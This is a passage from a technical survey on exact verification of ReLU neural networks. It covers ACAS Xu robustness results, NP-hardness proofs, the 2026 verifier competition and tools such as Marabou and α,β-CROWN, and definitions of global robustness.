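### Local robustness of one aircraft network

Katz and colleagues also checked local robustness in the l_inf norm for one of the networks, using five arbitrary inputs and five radii. The table shows the results for three of the inputs, with times in seconds.

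| Radius | Point 1 | Point 3 | Point 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | UNSAT, 57 | UNSAT, 1 | UNSAT, 6 |
| 0.025 | UNSAT, 609 | UNSAT, 53 | UNSAT, 221 |
| 0.05 | SAT, 24 | UNSAT, 99 | UNSAT, 1,331 |
| 0.075 | SAT, 239 | UNSAT, 436 | UNSAT, 4,344 |
| 0.1 | SAT, 135 | UNSAT, 863 | UNSAT, 14,560 |

Point 2 was also robust at every radius, and point 4 stopped being robust somewhere between 0.025 and 0.05. A user can narrow down such a threshold by binary search, running a new query at each step. Proofs take longer as the radius grows. At point 5, a radius ten times larger took over 2,000 times as long. Robustness at one point is also little evidence of robustness at another, and Katz and colleagues conclude that the acceptable radius has to be set separately for each input.

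### What the proofs leave out

None of these proofs shows that the aircraft will avoid a collision. Each property concerns one advisory at one moment, but an encounter involves a series of advisories, each of which affects the aircraft's path and which network is used next. A proof about collisions would need a model of how both aircraft move. Katz and colleagues point to earlier work that used such a model to find safe regions for a controller based on a lookup table, and suggest combining the two techniques. The proofs also take the inputs as given, so they do not cover faulty sensors.

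Even for single advisories, the properties cover only part of what the networks do. Properties 5 to 10 each concern one network out of 45, and some of their input regions are very narrow. For example, Property 5 applies only at distances between 250 and 400 feet and to relative headings within a range of 0.005 radians, or about 0.3 degrees. Its short description, "near and approaching from the left", is much broader, so judging such a proof requires reading the formal constraints as well.

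### Why exact verification is NP-complete

Complexity theory gives a partial answer to whether a better algorithm could avoid the timeouts and answer every query quickly. A problem is in the class P if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. It is in NP if every "yes" answer has evidence that can be checked in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time, and NP-complete if it is both NP-hard and in NP. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem would therefore give one for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists (P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it.

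The problem is to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that satisfies given linear constraints on its inputs and outputs. To show that this problem is in NP, Katz and colleagues use the input itself as evidence, since running the network on it is fast. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, point out that the evidence must also be short, and that Katz and colleagues don't rule out that the only solutions have an enormous number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use the state of each ReLU as evidence, which takes one bit per ReLU. Once the states are known, the query is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. If a linear program has a solution, it has one with reasonably few digits, which also closes the gap in the original argument.

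To show that the problem is NP-hard, both papers translate 3-SAT into it. A 3-SAT problem asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a formula made of clauses joined by "and", where each clause joins three variables or negated variables by "or". Sälzer and Lange use this example, with the variables renumbered here:

(x1 or x2 or x3) and (not x1 or x2 or not x3) and (not x2 or x3 or x4)

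Suppose for now that each input is either 1 (true) or 0 (false). Three small pieces of network, or gadgets, are enough to evaluate the formula:

- **Negation:** "not x" becomes 1 − x.
- **Clause:** "q1 or q2 or q3" becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3). This is 0 if all three are 0. If at least one is 1, the ReLU outputs 0 and the result is exactly 1, however many of them are true.
- **Conjunction:** the network adds up the outputs of the clauses, and the query requires the sum to equal the number of clauses.

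For the example, this gives

y = 3 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2 − x3) − ReLU(x1 − x2 + x3 − 1) − ReLU(x2 − x3 − x4)

and the query requires y = 3. If only x1 is true, all three ReLUs output 0, so y = 3 and the formula is satisfied. If x1 and x3 are true and the others false, the second ReLU outputs 1 and y is only 2, because the second clause is false.

The inputs to a network are real numbers, however, and linear constraints can restrict them to the range from 0 to 1 but not to just the values 0 and 1. If every input is 0.5, the three terms of every clause add up to 1.5, so every clause outputs 1. The query would therefore be satisfiable for every formula, even those with no solution.

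Katz and colleagues tried to rule out such inputs with an additional gadget, ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε), for a small ε. They required its output to lie between 0 and ε, which was supposed to keep x within ε of 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange show that this does not work. With ε = 0.1 and x = 0.5, the gadget outputs 0, which is allowed, and in fact every x between 0 and 1 passes. Their replacement is

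ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2 = |x − 1/2| − 1/2

which is 0 only if x is 0 or 1. This is the function F from the running example, shifted to the right by 0.5, so that its two decision boundaries fall on 0 and 1.

Sälzer and Lange then combine everything into a network with one hidden layer and one output. For a formula with n variables, the network computes

y = Σ |x_i − 1/2| − Σ ReLU(1 − the sum of the clause's three terms)

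where the first sum runs over the variables and the second over the clauses. The query restricts every input to between 0 and 1 and requires y = n/2. Each term of the first sum is at most 1/2, and the second sum can only lower the result. The output therefore reaches n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is satisfied. In the example, n is 4, the network has 11 ReLUs and the target is 2. The output is 2 if only x1 is true, 1 if x1 and x3 are true, and 0 if every input is 0.5.

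The same network shows that local robustness is hard to check. We can build a classifier from it that gives "yes" the score y and "no" the constant score n/2. When all inputs are 0.5, y is 0 and the label is "no". The l_inf ball of radius 0.5 around this point is exactly the set of inputs between 0 and 1, so the classifier is locally robust at this point if and only if the formula has no solution. For the example formula, it is not robust, and the input (1, 0, 0, 0), where the two scores tie, is a counterexample.

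These constructions also provide test cases. The 2026 competition had a benchmark called sat_relu, which encodes such formulas as ReLU networks.

Restricting the kind of network does not make verification much easier. Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem stays NP-hard even if every weight and bias is zero, one fixed positive number or one fixed negative number. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that the problem remains hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, for every full-dimensional input region bounded by linear constraints and every upper limit on the output.

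### What worst-case hardness means in practice

If P ≠ NP, no sound and complete verifier can answer every query in polynomial time. This limit concerns the hardest queries and is a poor guide to any particular trained network. A network with 300 ReLUs has 2^300 combinations of ReLU states, but Reluplex proved property 1 with an average of about 37,000 splits per network. Still, good results on some networks do not guarantee good results on another, as property 7 shows.

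The difficulty of verification depends more on the number of ReLUs than on the overall size of the network. Sälzer and Lange note that if the number of ReLUs is fixed, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, because a solver can try every combination of ReLU states. This is impractical for a network with 300 ReLUs.

A counterexample is easy to check, but unless NP equals co-NP (the class of problems whose "no" answers are easy to check), some true robustness properties have no short proof of any kind. If a solver records its reasoning for others to check, some of those records will therefore be very long.

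A verifier can avoid the hardness result by giving up completeness, as Lipschitz-based certification does.

### Does random noise make the problem easier?

The gadgets above depend on exact weights such as 1 and −1, but trained weights are never such round numbers. The hard networks might therefore be rare exceptions that stop being hard once a little noise is added to their weights. A well-known precedent is the simplex algorithm, which can take exponential time on specially constructed problems but takes polynomial time on average once small random noise is added to them.

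Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, shows that this hope fails for verification. The analysis starts from any network, adds independent Gaussian noise to every weight and bias, and asks for the expected time to verify the result. No sound and complete verifier can keep this time polynomial in the network's size, the number of bits and the inverse of the noise level for every starting network, unless NP is contained in BPP. (BPP is the class of problems that randomised algorithms can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error, and most researchers believe that it does not contain NP.)

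The proof again encodes formulas as networks, with four ReLUs per clause. The difference between the "yes" and "no" cases grows in proportion to the number of clauses m, and a gap of this size survives the noise with probability at least 1 − e^(−m/8). A fast verifier for noisy networks would therefore give a fast randomised algorithm for an NP-hard problem.

The starting network is still a worst case. The result shows that messy weights alone do not make verification easy, but trained networks may be easier to verify for other reasons.

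### Lower bounds that have lost their support

If P ≠ NP, NP-completeness implies that the hardest queries need more than polynomial time, but it doesn't give a more precise lower bound. To get one, researchers often assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on some formulas with n variables.

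The hypothesis is false. In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic independently found algorithms faster than it allows. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives one, with a computer-checked proof. According to Lance Fortnow's blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the OpenAI algorithm takes 2^O(n·log log n/√(log n)) steps, multiplied by a polynomial. This refutes the hypothesis because the exponent grows slightly more slowly than n. The total is still far more than polynomial, so P ≠ NP remains open, and verification remains NP-complete.

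At least one lower bound for verification depended on ETH. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) studies whether a network with ℓ layers and d inputs can produce a positive output. It gives an algorithm that takes about N^((ℓ−1)d) steps, where N is the length in bits of the network's description. It also argues that the exponent must grow in proportion to (ℓ + d)² in the worst case, because a substantially faster algorithm would contradict ETH. ETH can no longer be used to rule out such an algorithm, so the lower bound is now unproved. The original algorithm still works, and nobody has shown that a faster one exists. The argument derives a fast algorithm for a satisfiability problem from a fast verifier, so a fast satisfiability algorithm does not by itself provide a fast verifier.

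Existing verifiers do not become any faster either. A verification query can be translated into a 3-SAT formula, but the formula needs variables for all the arithmetic as well as for the ReLU states, so an algorithm that takes less time in terms of variables may not take less time in terms of ReLUs. The new algorithm would not help in practice anyway. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from OpenAI's paper that the algorithm with the stated running time is just an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store an input of that size. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of it will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, the method behind practical SAT solvers, which learns clauses from contradictions much as PICID does.

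### Questions that are harder still

All these results concern the search for one bad input to a fixed network. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, classifies the complexity of other questions, including whether a network contains a backdoor, a single trigger pattern that causes the wrong behaviour on every input an attacker adds it to. A search for a trigger has to consider all inputs for each candidate. If the trigger's values come from a finite set, the problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a complexity class one level above NP and co-NP. A polynomial number of robustness queries therefore cannot settle it unless several complexity classes that researchers believe to be distinct are equal.

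Uncertain weights cause a different difficulty. Suppose a hardware fault can change each weight slightly, and we want to know whether any combination of faults leads to a bad output. Each node now multiplies an unknown weight by an unknown value, so the constraints are no longer linear and the Reluplex encoding does not apply. Wurm proves that this problem is as hard as deciding whether a general system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, even for networks without ReLUs, which take only polynomial time to verify when the weights are fixed.

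The complexity of verification also depends on the type of arithmetic. Wurm cites a result by Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer that verification is PSPACE-complete when networks run in fixed- or floating-point arithmetic, as real programs do, and properties are stated in terms of individual bits. PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and it contains all of NP.

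## Choosing a complete verifier today

Anyone with a verification query today would use one of Reluplex's successors rather than Reluplex itself. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the leading tools as forms of branch and bound. They differ in how they compute bounds and what they learn from failed cases. Some run on CPUs, others mainly on graphics processors (GPUs).

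### Replacing a ReLU with straight lines

Computing a separate range for each node loses information about how the nodes depend on each other. Most current verifiers keep some of that information by bounding each ReLU between straight lines.

Suppose the input b of a ReLU lies between ℓ and u. If the range does not include both signs, the ReLU is stable, and f = b or f = 0 describes it exactly. If ℓ < 0 < u, the ReLU is unstable, and the verifier replaces f = ReLU(b) with three linear constraints:

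- f ≥ 0
- f ≥ b
- f ≤ u(b − ℓ)/(u − ℓ)

The third constraint is the line through the two ends of the ReLU's graph. Together the three enclose a triangle, so the method is called the triangle relaxation. (Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, print the denominator as u + ℓ, which is a misprint.)

In the running network with x between −1 and 1, both hidden nodes have inputs between −1 and 1, so the third constraint becomes f ≤ (b + 1)/2. The triangle has corners at (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1). At b = 0 it allows any f from 0 to 0.5, although the true value is 0. For the whole network, the two upper lines give

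N(x) = f1 + f2 ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1

This bound is the true maximum. Because x stays in the formulas until the end, it cancels, and the bound proves N(x) ≤ 1.5 without a split, which separate ranges do not.

Linear bound propagation applies this idea to a whole network. To find an upper bound, it works back from the output to the input, replacing each unstable ReLU with its upper line if its coefficient is positive and with a lower line if its coefficient is negative. The result is a linear function of the inputs, whose maximum over an l_inf ball is easy to compute. Lower bounds work the same way with the lines swapped.

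The triangle has two lower edges, but this method needs a single lower line, so it uses f ≥ αb for some α between 0 and 1. Every α in this range gives a sound bound, but some give much better bounds than others. In the running network, the lower lines give N(x) ≥ (α1 − α2)x. The bound is −1 when α1 = 1 and α2 = 0, and rises to 0, the true minimum, when α1 = α2. A verifier can therefore improve its bounds by optimising α.

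Even the best lines can give bounds that are too loose. Suppose a network subtracts one copy of the running network from another, using four separate ReLUs. The output is always 0, but the relaxation gives an upper bound of 1, because at x = 0 it allows the first copy to output 1 and the second to output 0. If the verifier splits on the first ReLU and takes the active case, x must be at least 0. This determines whether each of the other three ReLUs is active, and the upper bound drops to 0. The inactive case also gives an upper bound of 0.

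### From Reluplex to Marabou 2.0

The first version of Marabou, released in 2019, reimplemented Reluplex from scratch with its own simplex engine. It did little analysis of the network as a whole and supported only ReLU and maximum operations. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a much larger system.

Version 2.0 still handles a query as a set of linear and piecewise-linear constraints and still delays case splits, but it rewrites each ReLU so that a split only changes bounds. It adds a variable a = f − b and requires a ≥ 0 and f ≥ 0. The active case adds the bound a ≤ 0, which forces f = b, and the inactive case adds f ≤ 0, which forces f = 0. The tableau contains the equations needed for each split from the start, so the solver never has to rebuild it. Wu and colleagues found that this cut the simplex engine's running time by more than half.

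Marabou also has a new default procedure for repairing violated ReLUs, called DeepSoI, which adds up the violations of all the ReLUs and tries to reduce the total to zero. For example, suppose x in the running network is between −1 and 1, and the query requires an output between 0.5 and 1. The relaxation allows x = 0, f1 = 0.5 and f2 = 0, which violates the first ReLU by 0.5. If DeepSoI treats the first ReLU as active and the second as inactive, the total violation is (f1 − b1) + f2, which is linear, so a linear solver can minimise it. The total reaches zero at x = f1 = 0.5, which is a solution to the query. If DeepSoI treats both as active, the total is f1 + f2, which cannot fall below 0.5, so it has to try a different combination. Wu and colleagues report that DeepSoI consistently outperforms the original Reluplex procedure, and that it provably converges to a solution if one exists. It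 also helps to choose splits, by estimating which ReLU affects the total most.

The largest addition to Marabou is a component that reconstructs the network's layers from the constraints and computes bounds layer by layer. It offers seven methods, from interval arithmetic to mixed-integer programming, and uses linear bound propagation by default. Marabou runs it at every new point in the search and passes the tighter bounds directly to the solver.

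Users can replace Marabou's simplex engine with Gurobi, or let Gurobi solve the entire query as a mixed-integer problem after the initial bound tightening. Marabou can also divide a query into independent parts to run on several processors. With ten or fewer inputs it divides the input ranges by default, and with more inputs it splits ReLUs. It can also run the same query several times with different random seeds, which helps because DeepSoI makes random choices. Marabou now supports twelve types of operations, including some that are not piecewise linear.

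Wu and colleagues compared Marabou 2.0 with an early version on 745 queries, using one processor core and no external solver. Marabou 2.0 was at least twice as fast on 428 of them and at least ten times as fast on 263. Median peak memory use fell from 604 MB to 57 MB.

### NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN

Reluplex handles ReLUs in the theory solver instead of the SAT engine. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, returns to the original DPLL(T) design, in which the SAT engine chooses the ReLU states, and uses clause learning. Its theory solver computes bounds for the whole network under the states chosen so far, instead of running only plain simplex as early SMT solvers did, and uses Gurobi to solve the linear programs. These bounds can rule out a combination of states after only a few ReLUs have been assigned one.

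For example, suppose we query whether the four-ReLU network above can output at least 0.5. The initial upper bound of 1 is inconclusive, so the SAT engine assumes the first ReLU is active. The bound drops to 0, which contradicts the query, so the engine records that the first ReLU cannot be active. Assuming it is inactive also gives a bound of 0, so the answer is UNSAT.

α,β-CROWN, developed by a team led from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, relies on linear bound propagation much more heavily. It usually begins with an attack, since finding a counterexample settles the query at once. If the attack fails, it computes linear bounds, improving the values of α by gradient ascent. Only if these are inconclusive does it begin to split ReLUs. The β in the name refers to further adjustable parameters that bring the conditions from the splits, such as b ≥ 0, into the bound computation.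 The verifier can therefore take account of splits without solving a separate linear program for each subproblem. Bound propagation consists mainly of matrix operations, so a GPU can process many subproblems at once.

Each approach now uses techniques from the other. α,β-CROWN derives constraints from subproblems it has ruled out, as a clause-learning solver does. For small networks, it can pass the query, with tight bounds from the propagation step, to a mixed-integer solver. Marabou now uses linear bound propagation and, with PICID, clause learning.

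### The 2026 competition

The annual competition is the broadest comparison of these tools. In 2026, its main track had 24 sets of queries, or benchmarks, each chosen by at least half of the participants. Ladner and colleagues ran every tool on cloud machines of equal cost, and each team chose whether to use a GPU. The best tool on a benchmark received 100 points and the others a proportional share, so the maximum was 2,400. Finishing well within the time limit earned no extra points.

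The table shows the top four tools and two that ran only on CPUs.

| Tool | Hardware | Score | Queries solved (of 3,373) | ACAS Xu: proved | ACAS Xu: counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | GPU | 2344.0 | 3,164 | 139 | 47 |
| Vibecheck | GPU | 2278.6 | 3,108 | 139 | 47 |
| PyRAT | GPU | 1813.6 | 2,679 | 139 | 47 |
| NeuralSAT | GPU | 1725.5 | 2,637 | 139 | 44 |
| SuperSimple | CPU | 665.3 | 1,551 | 54 | 38 |
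| nnenum | CPU | 489.3 | 1,378 | 139 | 44 |

The ACAS Xu benchmark uses the aircraft networks and ten properties from the Reluplex study, but extends properties 1 to 4 to all 45 networks, for a total of 186 queries with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three tools answered every query, including property 7, on which Reluplex had run out of time, so the benchmark is now too easy to separate the best tools.

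SuperSimple runs an attack, then computes linear bounds, and returns "unknown" if neither settles the query. It never splits, so it is not complete, but it solved nearly half of the queries in the main track. It also solved about half of the ACAS Xu queries, so splitting makes a difference on the rest of that benchmark. nnenum's total is low partly because it was entered in only about half of the benchmarks.

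Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with an AI coding agent, Claude Code. It combines most of the field's known techniques, including optimised linear bounds and mixed-integer programming, with a new GPU-based branch-and-bound solver. It came within 3% of α,β-CROWN's score, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it.

Marabou came second in VNN-COMP 2023, where it solved 594 queries to α,β-CROWN's 721 and was the best of the CPU-based tools. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) lists it third, again running on CPUs. Marabou did not enter in 2025, when NeuralSAT came second according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), or in 2026, so it has not been compared directly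 with the current leaders for two years.

The scores also depend on tuning, because teams supply their own settings. The organisers hope to reduce this in future competitions, and NeuralSAT's developers say their tool needs no tuning. A heavily tuned tool may not do as well on a new kind of network as it does in the competition unless the user adjusts its settings.

### Where complete verifiers still run out of time

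For one benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six image classifiers with methods designed to make robustness easy to prove. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. The solver left 2,994 of the 60,000 queries unsolved, and these alone took about 35 days of computing time.

The average of 5% hides large differences. Two of the networks classify small colour images from the CIFAR-10 dataset and were tested at an l_inf radius of 2/255. They differ in width, meaning the number of nodes per layer:

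| Network | Accuracy | Certified robust accuracy | Unsolved queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wider | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |

We cannot tell which network is more robust, only which one α,β-CROWN can prove more about in the time allowed. The wider network seems less robust, but if all the unsolved queries hold, its certified robust accuracy would be 74.61%, compared with 72.62% for the other network.

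The competition used 60 of these queries, 18 of which had previously timed out. α,β-CROWN solved 38, Vibecheck 33, NeuralSAT 20 and PyRAT 16. The tools that tied on ACAS Xu solved very different numbers of these queries.

### Improvements tested in Marabou in 2026

Several recent papers present methods aimed at reducing the search, and four of them test these methods with Marabou. The methods do not depend on Marabou, and two of the papers also report results for α,β-CROWN.

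**Choosing better splits.** A poor choice near the top of the search tree makes the solver repeat extra work in every branch below it. Most rules for choosing a split rely on quick estimates, but Davis and colleagues try out splits before committing to one. At the top five levels of the tree, their method selects ten candidate ReLUs, simulates two levels of splitting for each, and counts how many other ReLUs become stable. If one side of a split stabilizes p ReLUs and the other side q, the score is pq/(p + q + 1). A split that stabilizes five on each side scores 2.3, while one that stabilizes nine on one side and one on the other scores only 0.8, since its harder side is hardly any easier than the original problem.

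With lookahead, Marabou solved 47 instead of 30 of the 235 queries in a benchmark about patterns of active neurons, and 94 instead of 82 of the 120 in a benchmark drawn from networks used in computer systems. The gains on handwritten digits were small, and in two of the eight comparisons Marabou solved slightly fewer queries. Lookahead's simulations also take time, so one easy query slowed from 0.2 to 2.5 seconds, though a hard one dropped from 538 seconds to 66. α,β-CROWN solved only two more queries in total with lookahead, but its average time fell on most benchmarks.

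Clause learning needs a contradiction to learn from, but *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (Davis and Wu, 2026) describes a way to find useful facts before the search starts. The method fixes each unstable ReLU first as active and then as inactive, and runs a quick bound computation for each case. If a case is impossible, the ReLU must be in the other state. Otherwise, the method records which other ReLUs' states the case determines. In the running network, each ReLU's state determines the other's. A SAT solver uses these facts to discard subproblems before any bound computation and to shorten the clauses that the verifier learns later.

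Davis and Wu tested this on top of Marabou with PICID, allowing 20 minutes and four processor cores per query:

| Benchmark | UNSAT | SAT | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 99 → 124 | 24 → 24 | 40 → 15 |
| Handwritten digits | 102 → 137 | 27 → 29 | 122 → 85 |
| Sentence classification | 242 → 266 | 596 → 575 | 238 → 235 |

The preparation took 2.6% of the running time on ACAS Xu and 19.2% on handwritten digits. Davis and Wu attribute the drop in SAT answers on the last benchmark to chance, because the method changes the order of the search and the solver may reach a counterexample later. In α,β-CROWN, the method proved between one and four more queries per benchmark. The ACAS Xu results suggest how far Marabou is behind the GPU-based tools. Even with this improvement, Marabou left 15 of 163 queries unsolved after 20 minutes, although it had much less hardware than the competition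 machines.

**Reusing learned clauses.** A binary search for the largest robust radius runs many nearly identical queries, and verifiers normally start each one from scratch. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) save learned clauses, which record impossible combinations of ReLU states, for later queries. This is sound if the later query is a refinement, meaning that it uses the same network and its input and output regions lie inside the earlier ones. For example, a combination that is impossible within radius 0.1 is also impossible within 0.05, but clauses learned at a smaller radius may not hold at a larger one. Binary search benefits because once a radius produces a counterexample, every later radius is smaller and can reuse its clauses. Elsaleh and colleagues measured speedups of up to 1.9 times across three kinds of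 task.

**Relaxing several ReLUs together.** The triangle relaxation treats each ReLU separately. In the running network at x = 0, it allows f1 = 0.5 and f2 = 0. But ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) always equals x, so the joint constraint f1 − f2 = x would rule this out. Computing joint constraints for every group of ReLUs takes a lot of computation. Shmuel and Katz compute them only for a small set of ReLUs, selected with the same rules verifiers use to choose splits. With this method, Marabou solved 49% more local robustness queries for handwritten digits, and its running time fell by 17%.

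### Matching the tool to the query

α,β-CROWN on a GPU is the best-supported choice for verifying the robustness of image classifiers in an l_inf ball. It solved 160 of 200 queries on the competition's CIFAR-100 benchmark, whose networks have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. Vibecheck solved 158, NeuralSAT 137 and PyRAT 119. Vibecheck is a serious alternative, but it is only a few months old and has little record outside the competition. Running two independent tools also helps catch errors, because if they disagree, one of them is wrong.

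Speed matters less when choosing a verifier for a network the size of ACAS Xu, with a few hundred ReLUs and a handful of inputs. nnenum solved 183 of the 186 queries without a GPU, though the organisers penalised it for one wrong answer. Marabou is the other main option on CPUs. It can divide the input ranges among processors, which suits networks with few inputs.

The strongest reason to choose Marabou is the need to verify an unusual property. Its Python interface accepts linear constraints on any variable, including hidden nodes, and lets users build a network by hand if the standard file format, ONNX, cannot represent it. Researchers used it this way to study whether users of Decima, a neural network that schedules computing jobs, could get a job scheduled earlier by misstating the resources it needs. Marabou proved this impossible for most of the job profiles examined and found counterexamples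 for some. It can also record a proof of an UNSAT answer for a separate program to check, though not in every mode.

This advantage is shrinking. VNN-LIB, the competition's format for properties, could not express linear relations between variables or properties that involve several networks until version 2.0 was released in 2026. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT took the top three places in the track that included benchmarks available only in the new format.

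NeuralSAT suits users who want GPU speed without adjusting settings, but the organisers counted 94 of its answers in 2026 as wrong or missing a valid counterexample, so users should check its results with particular care. Licences may also affect the choice. Marabou is open source and works without commercial software, while α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT need the commercial solver Gurobi for some or all tasks. PyRAT is closed source but free for academic research.

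With any verifier, it makes sense to run an attack first, then compute linear bounds, and start a complete search only for the queries that remain. If many of those time out, a longer time limit may not help much, and it may be better to retrain the network so that its robustness is easier to prove.

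## Stating global robustness and checking it exactly

Separate local robustness proofs cannot cover every input a classifier will meet after deployment. A global property covers all inputs at once, but it is hard to state one that a useful classifier can satisfy.

### Why the obvious definition fails

The obvious definition of global robustness requires any two inputs within distance ε of each other to receive the same label. The running classifier, which labels x "outer" when F(x) = |x| − 0.5 is positive and "inner" otherwise, violates this for every ε above 0, because the input 0.5 is inner and every slightly larger input is outer.

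The same happens to any classifier that uses two labels on a connected set of inputs. If we walk from an input with one label to an input with the other in steps no longer than ε, the label has to change during some step, and the two ends of that step are a counterexample. In the running example, walking from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 gives the pair 0.5 and 0.6. Training can move the boundary but not remove it, so a workable definition has to tolerate or exclude some of the pairs that straddle it.

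### Limiting the change in the scores

One solution is to define global robustness without labels. In *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) fix an input region, a distance ε and a limit δ. (Their paper uses δ for the distance and ε for the limit.) They call a network globally robust if, for any two inputs in the region within distance ε of each other, the score of every class differs by less than δ.

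In the running example's classifier, shifting x by at most 0.1 changes the outer score |x| by at most 0.1 and leaves the inner score at 0.5. The property therefore holds for every δ above 0.1. It fails at δ = 0.1 because the outer score rises by exactly 0.1 when x goes from 0.5 to 0.6.

This definition suits networks that output a quantity instead of a label. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an adaptive cruise control, which should not respond very differently to similar situations. For a classifier, the main question is whether the label changes, and the definition doesn't cover this. The step from 0.5 to 0.6 barely changes the scores but still flips the label.

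We can recover a statement about labels by adding a condition on the margin. The winning score can fall by almost δ while a competitor rises by almost δ, so any input with a margin of at least 2δ keeps its label. In the running classifier, this requires a margin of slightly more than 0.2, which is twice what is needed because the inner score never changes. Like the margin, δ is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the scores.

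### Abstaining near the boundary

Leino and colleagues keep the labels but let the classifier output ⊥ when its Lipschitz bound cannot guarantee the required radius. They call this classifier globally robust at radius ε if any two inputs within distance ε of each other receive the same label, or at least one receives ⊥. The inputs labelled ⊥ must therefore form a buffer along every decision boundary.

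For ε = 0.1, the running classifier becomes globally robust if it answers ⊥ whenever |x| is between 0.45 and 0.55, because every remaining inner input is then more than 0.1 away from every remaining outer one. But this buffer doesn't make each answer locally robust for the original classifier. The input 0.56 is still labeled outer, and a shift of 0.1 takes it to 0.46, which the original classifier labels inner. To rule this out, the buffer has to be twice as wide, from 0.4 to 0.6, which covers every input whose score F is within 0.1 of zero.

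A classifier that always answers ⊥ trivially satisfies the definition, so a claim of global robustness needs a second measure, such as certified robust accuracy, to show how often the classifier gives a useful answer. An attacker can also turn an answer into ⊥ under this definition, so the surrounding system needs to handle ⊥ safely.

### Requiring a minimum margin

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, leave the classifier unchanged and exempt inputs with a small margin. For a class c and a threshold τ, the property holds if every input with label c and a margin of at least τ keeps its label under every permitted perturbation. Their tool, VHAGaR, searches for the smallest such τ. It can also consider only label changes to one target class, for users who would accept a perturbed dog being labelled a cat but not a truck.

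In the running classifier, x = 0.6 has a margin of 0.1, and shifting it by 0.1 can move it to 0.5, which is labeled inner. Outer inputs with a larger margin keep their label, so the smallest threshold for the outer label is just above 0.1. Only inputs whose score is within 0.1 of zero can change label.

The threshold gives no information about inputs below it, many of which may be robust. It also depends on the worst place in the whole input space, so if a network's scores change slowly around every real image but steeply in some region of meaningless noise, that region determines the threshold for the real images too.

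### Restricting attention to realistic inputs

Excluding noise requires a mathematical description of realistic inputs. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Fijalkow and Gupta, 2019) uses a generative model for each class, a network that turns a random vector into an image of that class. Under its definition, a classifier is robust if, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random vector, every vector within distance ε of it produces an image that the classifier labels correctly. Unlike the other definitions, this one requires the label to be correct as well as stable.

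The perturbation applies to the random vector, not the pixels. Nearby vectors usually produce similar images, but ε does not specify exactly how far any pixel moves. The guarantee also depends on the quality of the generator. When Fijalkow and Gupta showed 100 generated digits to five people, four of the images were unrecognisable or looked like the wrong digit, so mislabelling those should not count against a classifier.

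Checking this property means drawing random vectors and running a local robustness proof for each one on the combined generator and classifier. Estimating the probability to within roughly 0.01 takes about 10,000 samples. At the time, a single proof on a medium-sized network took from dozens of seconds to a few minutes. At one minute per proof, the check would have taken about a week. Fijalkow and Gupta searched for counterexamples instead, and found them in under a minute.

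Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, describe realistic inputs with a probabilistic program, which builds examples of a class through a series of random choices. They estimate the probability that an input drawn from the program has a violation within distance r, and require the estimate to be close to the true value with high confidence. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 26,500 samples are enough for an error of at most 0.01 with 99% confidence, whatever the size of the network.

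That figure assumes that we can decide each sample correctly. To make this feasible, Li and colleagues accept an input if violations make up no more than a chosen fraction of the ball around it, and they estimate the actual fraction by sampling. If the chosen limit is above zero, the result describes robustness to random noise, and an attacker who searches the ball for the worst point may still succeed. They argue that a small fraction is tolerable because defences such as randomized smoothing can deal with rare violations.

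### Linking two copies of the network

A global robustness query has two unknown inputs, whereas a local query fixes one of them. Katz and colleagues therefore encode the network twice, with the same weights but separate variables, and constrain the two copies' inputs, x and x', to be close. For the l_inf norm, the constraint is −ε ≤ x_i − x'_i ≤ ε for each coordinate i.

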